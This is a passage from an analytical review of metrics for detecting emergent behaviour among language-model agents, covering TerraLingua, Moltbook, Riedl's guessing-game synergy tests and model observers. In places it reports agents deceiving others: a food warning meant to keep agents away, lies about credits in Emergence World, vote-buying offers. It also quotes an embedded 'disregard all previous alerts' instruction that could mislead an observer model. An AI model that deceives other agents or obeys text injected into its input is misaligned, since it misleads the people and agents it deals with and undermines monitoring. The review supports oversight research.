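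These figures are ratios of averages, and a few unusual runs could make them differ from the average of the runs' own ratios. Depth also need not grow in proportion to time. It would rise by one with each new artifact if every artifact revised the latest one, but if each descended from a single earlier artifact chosen at random, the typical depth of a new artifact would be only about 7 after 1,000 artifacts and 10 after 10,000. Dividing depth by lifetime would then unfairly favour short runs.

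If CORE's depth grew steadily, it would have been about 44 at step 419, the average lifetime in ABUNDANCE. If it grew with the square root of time, it would have been about 88, still below ABUNDANCE's 102. CORE would have been ahead at that step only if its growth had been even more concentrated at the start. The published averages therefore don't support the claim that CORE's agents built on earlier work faster, though they did end up with deeper lineages. The team has released its data, so anyone could test this claim by cutting the runs off at the same step.

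The comparison with INERT is much stronger, since its lineages were the shallowest even though its populations lived longest. But maximum lineage depth in INERT still averaged 51, so the observer can report a depth of several dozen even when no one has read an artifact.

Density, the share of possible links that exist, has the opposite bias. *TerraLingua* reports denser lineage graphs for ABUNDANCE and LONG MEMORY than for CORE. If each artifact has about the same number of ancestors, doubling the number of artifacts roughly halves the density, so short-lived populations tend to look denser. But CORE and CREATIVE had more "hubs", artifacts with over 30 links that combined many earlier texts and influenced many later ones.

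Depth also doesn't measure how many agents took part. The observer traces influences on modified artifacts as well as new ones. If each modification counts as a new step in a lineage, one agent that revises its diary 50 times will produce a depth of 50. Counting only links between different agents, or between agents of different generations, would be a better test of shared culture.

### Does the text become more complex?

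A long lineage could consist of trivial rewording, so *TerraLingua*'s complexity scores for artifacts matter here too. The program scales word rarity, compressed size, grammatical depth and surprisal to between 0 and 1 and adds them up. According to the paper's appendix, a word is rarer the fewer English Wikipedia articles contain it, and one that appears in none gets the highest rarity found in the collection. Compressed size is measured in bytes, minus 24 for a fixed header, and grammatical depth is the average number of steps from a word to the main word of its sentence. CREATIVE had the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.68 for CORE, 0.63 for ABUNDANCE and 0.60 for INERT.

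CREATIVE's score counts against any simple link between complexity and long accumulation, since its populations lasted only 108 steps on average. Prompting for innovation may be enough to produce elaborate texts quickly.

Length may explain part of the ranking, because a longer text usually has a larger compressed size even if its ideas are no more complex. The main text of *TerraLingua* instead lists "inverse compression rate", which would correct for length, so it is unclear which version produced the scores. Rarity is also flawed, because a misspelling or an invented name can count as highly sophisticated vocabulary.

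Averages over all artifacts also can't show whether lineages become more complex as they grow. To test this, an analyst would compare each artifact with its own ancestors, ideally at equal length. Complexity should rise in a survival guide that gains tested advice over ten versions, but not in one that agents only copy.

### Reply chains on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers far more conversations than these simulations. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", where others can vote, comment and reply to comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months, written by about 185,000 agents. People set up these agents and may steer them, so Moltbook isn't a controlled test of emergence, but it does show how long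 reply chains get when many agents meet without a common task.

Studies of Moltbook measure the length of an interaction chain by depth, counting a direct reply to a post as depth 1 and a reply to that reply as depth 2. Most chains are very short. Holtz examined 115,031 comments from the first three and a half days and found an average depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5, with 93.5% of comments receiving no reply. Holtz cites earlier work in which human Reddit threads commonly reached depths of 10 or more when a conversation developed.

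*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) compared Moltbook's first week with Reddit threads from the same period, using the same methods, and found that the Reddit threads were substantially deeper. On Moltbook, a reply usually came within seconds or not at all. Eziz thinks this fits agents that rarely return to a thread. If so, the short chains may reflect how often the agents check the site more than their ability to hold a conversation. A designer could probably lengthen the chains by notifying agents of replies.

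Holtz also classifies threads by shape, defining a "deep chain" as one with at least five comments, a maximum depth of 4 or more, and fewer than 30% of its comments attached directly to the post. Holtz puts 5% of threads in this class, but that is hard to reconcile with the average depth. There were about 8,200 replies to other comments. Even if all of them were at depth 2, the average would already be 1.07, and nearly 700 threads reaching depth 4 would raise it to about 1.09. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the average seems the safer figure.

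Larger collections contain a few much longer chains. *Form Without Function* (2026) covers 519,297 threads with at least one comment. In 85.6% of them no comment received a reply, and only about 0.5% reached depth 3, although the deepest reached 47. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions were completely flat and that the median maximum depth was 3. Their figures are higher largely because they looked at discussions with at least 25 comments, while *Form Without Function* includes threads with a single comment, which can't be deeper than 1.

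De Marzo and colleagues found that a discussion's size hardly affected its depth. Depth grew roughly as n^0.1, where n is the number of comments, so a discussion with ten times as many comments was about 26% deeper. Breadth grew as n^1.1. Their analysis of shape leaves out discussions of 100 comments or more. These make up 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments, so the analysis could have excluded the longest exchanges.

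Their results also show that on Moltbook, as on Reddit and Twitter, a thread's depth multiplied by its breadth is roughly proportional to its size, n. A branching process at the critical point, where each comment attracts one reply on average, would produce this pattern with depth and breadth both growing as √n. On Moltbook, however, depth is nearly constant and breadth grows with size. An analyst who checked only the product might have missed this difference and concluded that the agents converse as people do.

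All these depths count only explicit replies, the same rule that gave 1.33 instead of 4 for the eight-event log. Two agents could continue an argument in separate posts, and every thread would remain flat. However, Holtz found that when one agent had replied to another, the second had replied back anywhere on the site in only about 20% of cases, which suggests that most of the missing conversation was not taking place in other threads.

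A long thread may not be an exchange. In 39.5% of the threads in *Form Without Function*, one agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments. Some of these agents wrote five or more comments, which the paper calls monologues. When an agent keeps replying to itself, each comment adds to the thread's depth. Requiring consecutive events to come from different agents would exclude such chains.

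### Long chains of thanks and one-message deceptions

That requirement would not exclude two agents who keep thanking each other. Ninety steps of thanks would form a chain 15 times as long as the one that led from A's food offer to a rota, so length alone is a poor measure of complexity.

One correction is to count each event type only once per chain. The path to the rota has a post, a reply, a transfer, a message, a request and an agreement, so it still scores 6, while the chain of thanks scores 1. But this score depends on the coding scheme, and 40 different offers in a difficult negotiation would count as one event. For important chains, it is better to have a person or a model mark the events that changed what the agents knew, owned or had agreed to do.

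Corrections of this kind do not help with serious behaviour that takes only one event. The agent that wrote FoodWarning1 needed only one artifact to try to keep others away from food. If the plan worked, some agents did not walk south, but a log does not record walks that never happened. The deception could succeed and still appear as a chain of length one, among thousands of harmless notes of the same length, so an analyst who reads only the longest chains would miss it.

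## Counting the agents in an event and testing whether they act together

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also propose counting the distinct agents who take part in one event. This measure distinguishes a chain of 90 messages in which two agents thank each other from a single event in which three agents agree on a rota.

In the eight-event log, two posts involve one agent each, five events involve two, and the agreement on the rota involves three. The mean is 15/8, or 1.875 agents per event. As with chain length, the figure depends on what the analyst counts.

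| What the analyst counts | Agents in each | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who acts or is addressed in a logged event | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.875 | 3 |
| The same, plus B as a reader of A's food offer | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Only those who act in a logged event | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Everyone in a causal chain, treated as one event | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

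Counting only the agents who act gives the lowest mean, but it makes the agreement stand out as the only thing several agents did together. Treating each chain as one event has the opposite effect, because over a run of several weeks most agents will probably be connected through some chain. The count could then approach the whole population even if no more than two agents ever dealt with each other at once.

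The layout of the world also affects the count. A message in TerraLingua reaches everyone within a fixed radius, so a count of everyone addressed mostly measures how crowded the grid is around the sender. Dividing the count by the number of agents who could have taken part makes crowded and sparse areas easier to compare.

### Groups and pairs

An ordinary network links agents in pairs, so it would represent the rota as three links: A–B, A–D and B–D. Each of those pairs had already interacted earlier in the log, so the network would look the same if the three had never made an agreement. A hyperedge is a link that can join more than two agents. Representing the agreement as one hyperedge containing A, B and D distinguishes it from three private conversations.

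A hyperedge still needs a record of what each agent did. A broadcast that 100 agents hear and a plan that 100 agents carry out are both large events, but the broadcast has one actor and the plan has 100. One way to tell them apart is to remove an agent. Losing one listener barely changes the broadcast, but the plan may fail if no other agent does the missing agent's part. If another agent takes over that part, that is good evidence that the agents are adjusting to one another.

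Roles matter even in small events, because one agent can make an offer that the other never accepts. In the Emergence World town where all ten agents used Grok, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues checked the votes and credit transfers and found only two completed trades across all five worlds. In one of them, the recipient publicly disowned the deal and returned the money. No bribe to harm or pressure a third agent was completed. Counting every offer as a two-agent event would greatly overstate how often agents made deals.

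Akkil and colleagues filter out individual habits by counting a standard tool as adopted only if at least three of the ten agents used it during the run. By this rule, the mixed town adopted 82.1% of the 117 non-criminal tools, the Gemini town 76.9%, the Claude town 72.6%, the Grok town 56.4% and the GPT-5-mini town 21.4%. Agents also invented two tools, calling one six times and the other three times, but neither tool had three users.

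This rule is useful for measuring how widely a practice spread, but it combines activity from 15 days, so three agents who each used a research tool alone on different days would satisfy it even if they had never met.

### Acting alike without acting together

If it starts to rain and ten agents go indoors, a log could reasonably record one event with ten participants, even though none of them needed to know what the others were doing. Language-model agents are especially prone to acting alike without coordinating, because many copies of one model may receive nearly the same prompt.

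Votes in the Claude town are harder to interpret. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or almost six per proposal, and 98% were in favour. The agents may have negotiated until they agreed, or, as copies of the same model, they may have independently reached the same view. Agents in the mixed town cast the most votes of the five towns, and the approval rate there was close to 55%. The lower rate fits the second explanation, but the mixed town's agents may also have had more to disagree about.

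Counting participants can't settle such cases, so researchers have proposed tests of whether a group has some joint organisation. These tests measure how evenly interactions are spread, what the group can reach that its members can't alone, and how much the agents' choices predict when taken together.

### When interaction counts stop looking random

Chan (2011), in *Interaction Metric of Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Simulation*, proposes counting each agent's interactions and looking at the distribution. If Cᵢ(t) is the number of interactions of agent i up to time t, its score is that number divided by the highest number for any agent:

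Yᵢ(t) = Cᵢ(t) / maxⱼ Cⱼ(t)

If all agents meet others at random and at similar rates, each score is the sum of many small chance contributions, so a histogram of the scores should be roughly normal (bell-shaped). Chan treats a departure from this shape as a sign of emergence.

The experiments used three simple models. In the Game of Life, every cell interacts with the same neighbours at every step, so Chan counted how often each cell changed state. The "boids" model simulates birds that avoid crowding, match their neighbours' direction, and steer towards the middle of the group. The last model simulates particles that bounce off one another.

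| Model | What appeared | Histogram of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, standard rules | Blocks, blinkers and gliders | Long tail on the right |
| Game of Life, altered rules | Changing, random-looking cells | Roughly normal |
| Boids, all three rules | Flocks | Spike at the right |
| Boids without alignment | No flocks | Roughly normal |
| Colliding particles | Random movement | Roughly normal |

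The method takes little computation and doesn't require describing the pattern in advance. But Chan judged normality from the histograms and doesn't claim that the method works for every model. An early test might also have signalled emergence before any flocks had formed, because the boids' histogram was fairly uniform at first, and a uniform distribution isn't normal either.

A more serious problem is that language-model agents often differ from the start. In Emergence World's mixed town, the two agents driven by Claude took 8,168 actions between them, while the three driven by Grok took 2,277. Differences in how active the models were, or in how long their agents survived, could produce a lopsided histogram even if the agents weren't acting together. Ten agents are also too few for a histogram to have a clear shape.

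### What the group reaches that its members cannot

A different approach compares the group with its members acting alone. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, build on a proposal by Kubik and define a set of candidate states by subtraction:

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

L_whole contains the states the system reaches when its agents interact. L_sum contains every possible combination of the states each agent reaches alone. L_ξ contains the states in L_whole that are not in L_sum.

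Suppose agents A and B can each stand in a field or at a heavy gate that opens only if both push. Alone, each agent can reach either place but can't open the gate. Combining their solo states gives four possibilities, all with the gate shut. Together, A and B can also reach a state with the gate open, which remains after the four combined solo states are subtracted from the states they can reach together.

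Kubik treated every surviving state as emergence. Szabo and Teo treat these states as a starting point, because it may take several of them to identify an emergent property. For example, one snapshot of birds close together could be an accident, but a series of such snapshots suggests a flock.

The subtraction takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 20 agents could each be on any of TerraLingua's 2,500 cells, their positions alone would have 2,500²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁶⁷, combinations. According to Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, an earlier version of the method worked for only ten simulated birds, for which L_sum contained more than ten million states.

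Language-model agents also break some of the method's assumptions. Szabo and Teo assume that agents' rules of behaviour never change, and they stop the simulation when the system returns to a state it has already been in. If the state includes everything the agents have written, it may never repeat. Almost every conversation would also produce candidate states under their definition, because an agent alone can't answer someone else's message.

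To reduce the cost, Szabo and colleagues skipped L_sum and looked for moments with a lot of interaction. One of their methods extends Chan's counts. If N(t) is the number of birds that respond to a neighbour at time t, the score for that moment is:

D′(t) = (N(t) − N_min) / (N_max − N_min)

N_min and N_max are the lowest and highest values in the run, so the score ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed only after the run ends. An alternative uses the distance between each bird and its nearest neighbour. Both versions could handle 4,096 birds.

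But at that size, the counting version put 2,583 of the 4,868 states in the top fifth of the scale, compared with 442 for the distance version. An analyst who used the counting version as a filter would still have more than half of the run to read. Szabo and colleagues had not yet tested how many of the selected states were emergent, or how many emergent states the filters missed.

They also warn that the counts omit indirect interaction. For language-model agents, counting reads as interactions would partly fill this gap.

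Szabo and colleagues also compared the pattern of interactions in a run with a reference pattern from 20 birds that had formed a flock. This let them recognise flocking among 50 to 100 birds. A safety team could look for a known kind of collusion in the same way, but the team would need an earlier example of it.

### Information that exists only in the combination

The gate opens only when both agents push, which suggests a more general way to look for joint organisation. Synergy is information about an outcome that several sources provide together but not separately. Researchers measure it with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

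I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The sum runs over all possible pairs of values, and the answer is in bits. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 only if they differ.

| A | B | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If an observer knows only that A chose 0, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the formula, every pair of A's choice and the outcome has probability 1/4, which equals the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so A's choice alone provides no information, and neither does B's. If the observer knows both choices, the outcome is certain. Each combination of choices and outcome that occurs has probability 1/4, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4 × 1/2, so the two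 choices together provide log₂ 2, or one bit, all of which is synergy.

Now suppose B always copies A, and the outcome is whatever they chose. Each choice alone gives one bit, and so do both together. This information is redundant. The usual decomposition for two sources has four parts:

I(A and B; outcome) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

In the first example, A and B choose randomly and independently, so the synergy comes entirely from the rule that produces the outcome. In the second, B follows A perfectly and the synergy is zero. Synergy is therefore different from coordination, and a test for coordination needs controls that show whether the agents are responding to each other.

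### A guessing game for groups of language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to a game from earlier research on human groups. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many other agents there are.

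Agents do badly at this game if they all behave identically. If the target is 104 and ten agents all guess 10, their total of 100 is too low. If they all move to 11, their total of 110 is too high, and they can keep alternating forever. They would reach the target if six guessed 10 and four guessed 11. Human groups solve the game reliably by settling into different roles.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, varying group size and temperature (a higher temperature makes the model's choices more random). Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. The main experiment used groups of ten agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions.

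In the plain condition, agents received an explanation of the game and instructions to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the "theory of mind" condition, agents kept their personas and also had instructions to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so any division of roles there is partly a response to those instructions.

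#### What Riedl measured

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess, so that each value showed whether an agent had contributed more or less than its share. The main analyses then sorted these values into two categories, low and high. One test, called the practical criterion, concerns the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

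Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's value in round t. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions does. Redundancy lowers S because the sum counts the same information once for every agent that carries it, so a group with real synergy can still have a negative S.

Another test, "emergence capacity", measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next pair of guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs of agents. I₃ measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and G₃ is the part of that information that the best pair among the three doesn't give. Riedl also fitted statistical models to test whether particular agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others.

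As controls, Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which breaks any link between an agent and a role. Another rearranged blocks of rounds in time. Riedl describes this in the main text as disrupting alignment between agents, but in the appendix as moving the blocks for all agents together, which keeps guesses from the same round aligned. A stricter control subtracted the behaviour of naive agents that only perform binary search. Groups of these agents succeed only when the target is divisible by the number of agents.

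#### What the groups did

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the main findings concern how the groups behaved.

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. But the p-values of all the groups combined gave very strong evidence of an effect, which can happen when many groups lean slightly in the same direction. The result is therefore evidence about GPT-4.1 groups in general, and is little help in telling whether a particular run contains coordination.

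The pair test found significant synergy in about 32% of groups. Its results for the three conditions changed with the analysis:

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy, two categories | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value for pair synergy, three categories, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.0000032 | 0.991 |
| p-value for pair synergy, three categories, naive agents subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
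| p-value for I₃, time trends removed | 0.974 | 0.846 | below 0.000001 |

When time trends are removed, the plain and persona groups pass the pair test and the theory-of-mind groups fail it, but the results reverse when naive agents are subtracted. Riedl interprets the stricter control as isolating real complementarity between agents, and attributes the failure under the other control to sparse data. This is plausible, but the finding needs to be repeated on new data because its direction depends on the control.

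The I₃ result favours the theory-of-mind groups much more clearly. Their agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and the other groups' guesses did not. But G₃ was around zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so adding a third agent to the best pair did not improve the prediction. Riedl concludes that the stability came from alignment between pairs, not from anything that needed three agents at once. These results are evidence that the agents acted jointly, but not that all ten followed a shared plan.

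Agents also differed more consistently from one another in the persona condition than in the plain one, and even more consistently with the theory-of-mind instruction. Some of their written reasoning fits this pattern. For example, one agent explained that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". The particular personas a group received had no detectable effect on its success or synergy.

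To test whether synergy and redundancy predict success, Riedl measured them in the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Neither predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). One interpretation is that a group needs its members to pursue the same goal and contribute different things towards it. Evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was weaker (p = 0.053).

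#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and condition. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 14%, and its groups usually got stuck alternating between too high and too low.

The combined pair test was highly significant for the 8B model even though its groups mostly failed to coordinate on the task, so a group can have a positive synergy score without coordinating successfully. The practical criterion showed no combined effect for that model or for Gemini, although Gemini's groups were the most successful of the four.

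Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, had a different problem. Its agents recognised that the group was oscillating and tried to work out what the others would do, but sometimes never stopped reasoning, so thinking more about other agents doesn't necessarily improve coordination. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

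### Definitions of synergy disagree

Mutual information has a standard formula, but researchers have not agreed on how to divide it into redundancy and synergy. Riedl's main analysis uses Williams and Beer's definition. In a robustness check that changed both the definition and the correction for small samples, the share of groups with significant pair synergy fell from about 32% to 20%.

The choice of redundancy definition matters most when the outcome is a pair of future actions. Suppose A and B each choose 0 or 1 at random and then repeat their own choice in the next round. Their current choices together provide two bits about the next pair of choices, and each choice alone provides one. Under the Williams and Beer definition, one bit is redundancy and the other is synergy, even though neither agent affects the other. The alternative in Riedl's robustness check, which sets redundancy to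 the smaller of the two agents' separate contributions, gives the same result. Other definitions assign no redundancy to the two independent agents in this case, and therefore give no synergy.

Agents with stable habits could therefore score well on the pair test without coordinating. Rearranging the rounds doesn't fully rule this out, because it also breaks up each agent's habits. The comparison with naive agents is a better safeguard, since those agents have habits but do not coordinate. For this reason, the version of the test that only the theory-of-mind groups passed deserves more weight, though its p-value of 0.025 is not very strong evidence.

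### Larger groups need far more data

To estimate synergy, an analyst has to know how often each combination of current and future behaviour occurs. With two categories of behaviour, a pair of agents has four possible current states and four possible next states, or 16 combinations. A 15-round game provides only 14 transitions from one round to the next. With three categories there are 81 combinations, so most never occur in a game that long.

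Predicting the next choices of all ten agents from their current ones would involve 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Riedl therefore mostly tests pairs and triplets, and acknowledges that these tests will miss organisation that exists only in larger groups. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of information, so an uncorrected analysis can find synergy in noise.

Long runs provide more data, but language-model agents can also do more than guess high or low. With the six event types from the eight-event log, a pair of agents would have 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations, while a TerraLingua agent lives for at most 100 steps and so provides at most 99 transitions. An agent in Emergence World might take thousands of actions, but its behaviour may follow different rules on day 12 than on day 1, and pooling data across days could hide a change or create a false pattern.

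The number of possible groups grows too. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 triplets and 15,504 groups of five. A practical approach is to use hyperedges or interaction chains to choose a few groups whose members have interacted, and test only those. This would miss agents that coordinate without visible contact, as Riedl's agents had to.

### Coordination can help or harm

Szabo and Teo want analysts to sort emergent properties into beneficial and harmful ones, and give unwanted synchronisation between computers in a network as an example of harm. None of the scores distinguishes the two, because ten agents that divide up a search for food could have the same number of participants and the same synergy as ten that divide up the work of hiding a theft.

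In Riedl's game, the analyst knows the goal and can test whether joint behaviour relates to it, but in an open-ended town the analyst may not know that a group has a goal. The analyst can use the scores to choose which agents and which period to examine, but someone still has to read what the agents were doing.

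## Having people and language models read the log

A score can show that activity changed at some point in a run, but a reader has to work out what the agents started doing differently. For example, nobody could have worked out from the slight rise in box movement that the hide-and-seek agents were riding boxes. But at 30 seconds per decision, one person would need 500 hours to read the 60,000 decisions in a full TerraLingua run. Teams therefore give most of the reading to language models, and then need to know how often the models are right.

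### What people find believable

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt want people to judge how plausible a behaviour is, but they don't suggest how. The believability study from Smallville is a useful example. At the end of the two game days, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to events and their reflections. They collected answers from the full system and from three versions without access to parts of their memory. Crowd workers also watched replays of the agents' lives and answered in character.

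Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed to rank video-game players. A higher rating means that evaluators usually ranked that source's answers above the others.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
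| No reflections (conclusions the agent had drawn from its memories) | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowd workers | 22.95 |
| No reflections, plans or stored observations | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. The researchers recruited the crowd workers to provide a baseline of basic competence, not expert performance, so the full system's win over them is a modest result.

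Ranking suits this kind of judgement because people find it easier to say which of two answers is more believable than to score one answer out of ten. But the evaluators judged what individual agents said in interviews, not whether it was plausible for five agents to turn up at a party. That question is closer to what a test for emergent behaviour needs.

A believable answer can also be false. One agent, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently because he shared a name with the 18th-century economist. Evaluators could look at the agent's memories, but someone judging only whether an answer sounds right could easily miss this kind of fabrication.

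### Plausible stories and implausible discoveries

Language models learn from human writing, so their agents often act out stories that people already know. For example, the late conflict in TerraLingua between the command hub and its rebels reads like the history of a small dictatorship, but only checking where the agents went could show whether the hub had any power. The hub told everyone to report to (0, 6). TerraLingua's coordinates are relative to each agent, so (0, 6) means six cells north of the agent reading it. Agents who read the order in different places, or remembered it after moving, would have gone to different cells.

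Box-riding, by contrast, would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know about the flaw in the simulated physics, so an analyst who discarded implausible behaviour would have missed it. Yet it was the most useful discovery in the experiment because it exposed that flaw.

It would help to ask evaluators separately whether the behaviour resembles something people do and whether the log shows how it came about. Yuriko's claim about her neighbour resembles human behaviour, but the log shows little of how it arose. Box-riding bears little resemblance to anything people do, but the log shows clearly how it developed, and behaviour of this kind deserves the most attention.

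Evaluators also need to know where the agents' ideas came from. Cognizant (2026) describes planting a satirical scripture in the TerraLingua world, with six commandments about ranking well with language models, and reports that it became an ethical framework for the agents. A reader who saw only the later artifacts might have concluded that the agents had invented a religion. The scripture's spread may still be emergent, even though its text was planted.

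### How TerraLingua's observer reads a run

*TerraLingua* calls its model observer the "AI Anthropologist". It starts running after a simulation has ended, so the agents can't see its judgements or learn to get favourable ones.

The observer first reads the log of one agent's whole life, with one line per step. Each line contains the agent's action, message and memory, the messages it received, its energy and remaining time, and the artifacts it was carrying. The observer picks from eight event tags, such as "kill" and "deception", and 12 behaviour tags, such as "foraging" and "altruism". It may use a tag only if it can support it with an exact quotation from the log.

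The observer must also merge similar events into one entry, so an agent that stole energy 30 times could get the same single tag as an agent that stole once. The aggression figure for ABUNDANCE, 0.093 per agent, counts the observer's entries, so it is a poor measure of how many attacks took place.

Next, the observer audits the tags against the log. It passes, revises or rejects each one, and the program discards the rejects. Some tags have their own tests. A kill, for instance, needs evidence that one agent caused another's death, and misinformation needs a contradiction between a message and what its sender had observed. But the prompt's description of the log doesn't include the food or other agents that an agent could see, so the observer might be able to detect a lie about where food was only if the agent had written the truth in its memory. The observer is also instructed to verify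 existing tags and not to annotate from scratch, so the audit can remove false alarms but is unlikely to find anything the first pass missed.

To study groups, the program builds a network in which each interaction adds to the tie between two agents:

| Interaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Seeing each other | 0.1 |
| Sending a message | 0.5 |
| Giving energy | 1 |
| Stealing energy | −1 |
| Exchanging an artifact | 5 |
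| Being parent and child | 10 |

Two unrelated agents would need 20 messages to match the tie between a parent and child, so many of the groups are probably families. When the program looks for communities, it ignores the minus sign, on the reasoning that enemies are socially connected too. It is unclear whether it does this before or after adding up the weights. Two agents with five gifts and five thefts between them would have a tie of 10 if the program drops the signs first, and zero if it adds the weights first.

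The program then finds communities by spreading labels through the network. Each agent starts with its own label and repeatedly picks up labels that are common among its neighbours. It ends up in every community whose label makes up a large enough share of those it has collected. An agent can therefore belong to several communities, although few did.

Finally, the observer reads the combined logs of each community and applies a different set of tags, such as "coalition formed", "punishment" and "division of labour". The rules are stricter here, and the observer must support each behaviour with quotations from at least two different steps. It must also omit any event or behaviour in which its confidence is below 3 out of 10.

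The observer never reads the logs of agents from different communities side by side, so the way the program groups agents into communities limits what the observer can find. The grouping can also make a community seem to share more culture than it does. On average, about 41% of the agents in a community read a given artifact from that community, compared with 6% of outsiders. *TerraLingua* presents this gap as a sign of collective memory, but some gap would exist even without a shared culture, because agents who spend time near one another are more likely to be in the same community and to step on the same artifacts.

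The tags that matter most for emergence are checked the least. The observer can tag a group as having "cultural norms" or a "hierarchy" with a one-sentence explanation and no quotation. The audit prompts cover events and behaviours but not these tags. The finding that groups in INERT had the least division of labour therefore depends on tags that the process did not verify.

*TerraLingua* reports comparing the observer's analyses with human assessments, but it doesn't give an agreement figure or say how many people took part, so the observer's accuracy is unknown. A useful comparison would also report how well the people agreed with one another, since human coders often reach only moderate agreement on subtle categories. If two people agree on 70% of the tags for "altruism", a model that agrees with each of them 70% of the time does about as well as another person would.

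### Fixed metrics and fixed tags

The team chose a model observer because they distrust fixed metrics. Researchers designing a metric have to decide in advance what to count and how it can vary, but an open-ended system may produce something new in a way nobody anticipated. For example, the number of artifacts doesn't show whether any became an institution, and a complexity score doesn't show what a text means. A language model can describe a pattern in words nobody chose beforehand. In one community, the observer identified a system of shared notes that "resembles academic publication and citation".

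That description is a good argument for having a reader. But the published comparisons between conditions use counts of tags, which are also dimensions the team chose in advance, though with more flexible rules for applying them. If TerraLingua's agents had discovered something like box-riding, the observer would probably have tagged it as "tool use".

The list includes an "unexpected" tag with a free-text description, but the observer can use it only for emergent patterns that no other tag fits. Broad tags such as "creativity" and "strategic planning" fit many behaviours, so few are likely to be tagged "unexpected". The written results don't describe any that were.

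A simple change would be to let the observer mark something as surprising as well as giving it an ordinary tag. Another would be to have it describe each agent's life before it sees the list of tags. The analyst could then check the descriptions for anything the tags left out.

The agents write the text that the observer model reads, and some of it is phrased as instructions. One TerraLingua artifact, SupremeOverride, contained the instruction to "disregard all previous alerts". It was aimed at other agents, and there is no sign that it affected the observer, but a model that reads thousands of such texts could mistake one for part of its own instructions. The observer's prompt should therefore clearly separate the log from the task.

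### Checking a model's accusations

The best test of a model observer's accuracy comes from Emergence World. To find violations that leave no obvious trace, such as lying to another agent, Akkil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns, in batches of 50. The model classified each action as a violation or not, and labelled each violation by type. Its instructions defined deception as a deliberate false claim and excluded casual exaggeration.

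The model flagged 81 actions as deceptive. The team then checked every flag against the town's records, which included each transfer and theft of credits, the outcome of each proposal, and the log of tool calls.

| Town | Flags | Verified | Declared experiments | False | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
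| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

Only 39 of the classifier's 81 flags were verified deceptions, so its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was at least 48%. It would be 83% if all the experiments and uncheckable claims were also deceptive.

Most of the verified lies were about money. In the Grok town, an agent named Mira told others it was dying and needed a credit while it held about 15. Each agent's prompt displays its balance, so a false claim of poverty is hard to explain as ignorance. Other cases are less clear. In the mixed town, two seconds after a transfer failed for lack of funds, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The records prove the statement was false, but Genome may not have noticed that the transfer failed.

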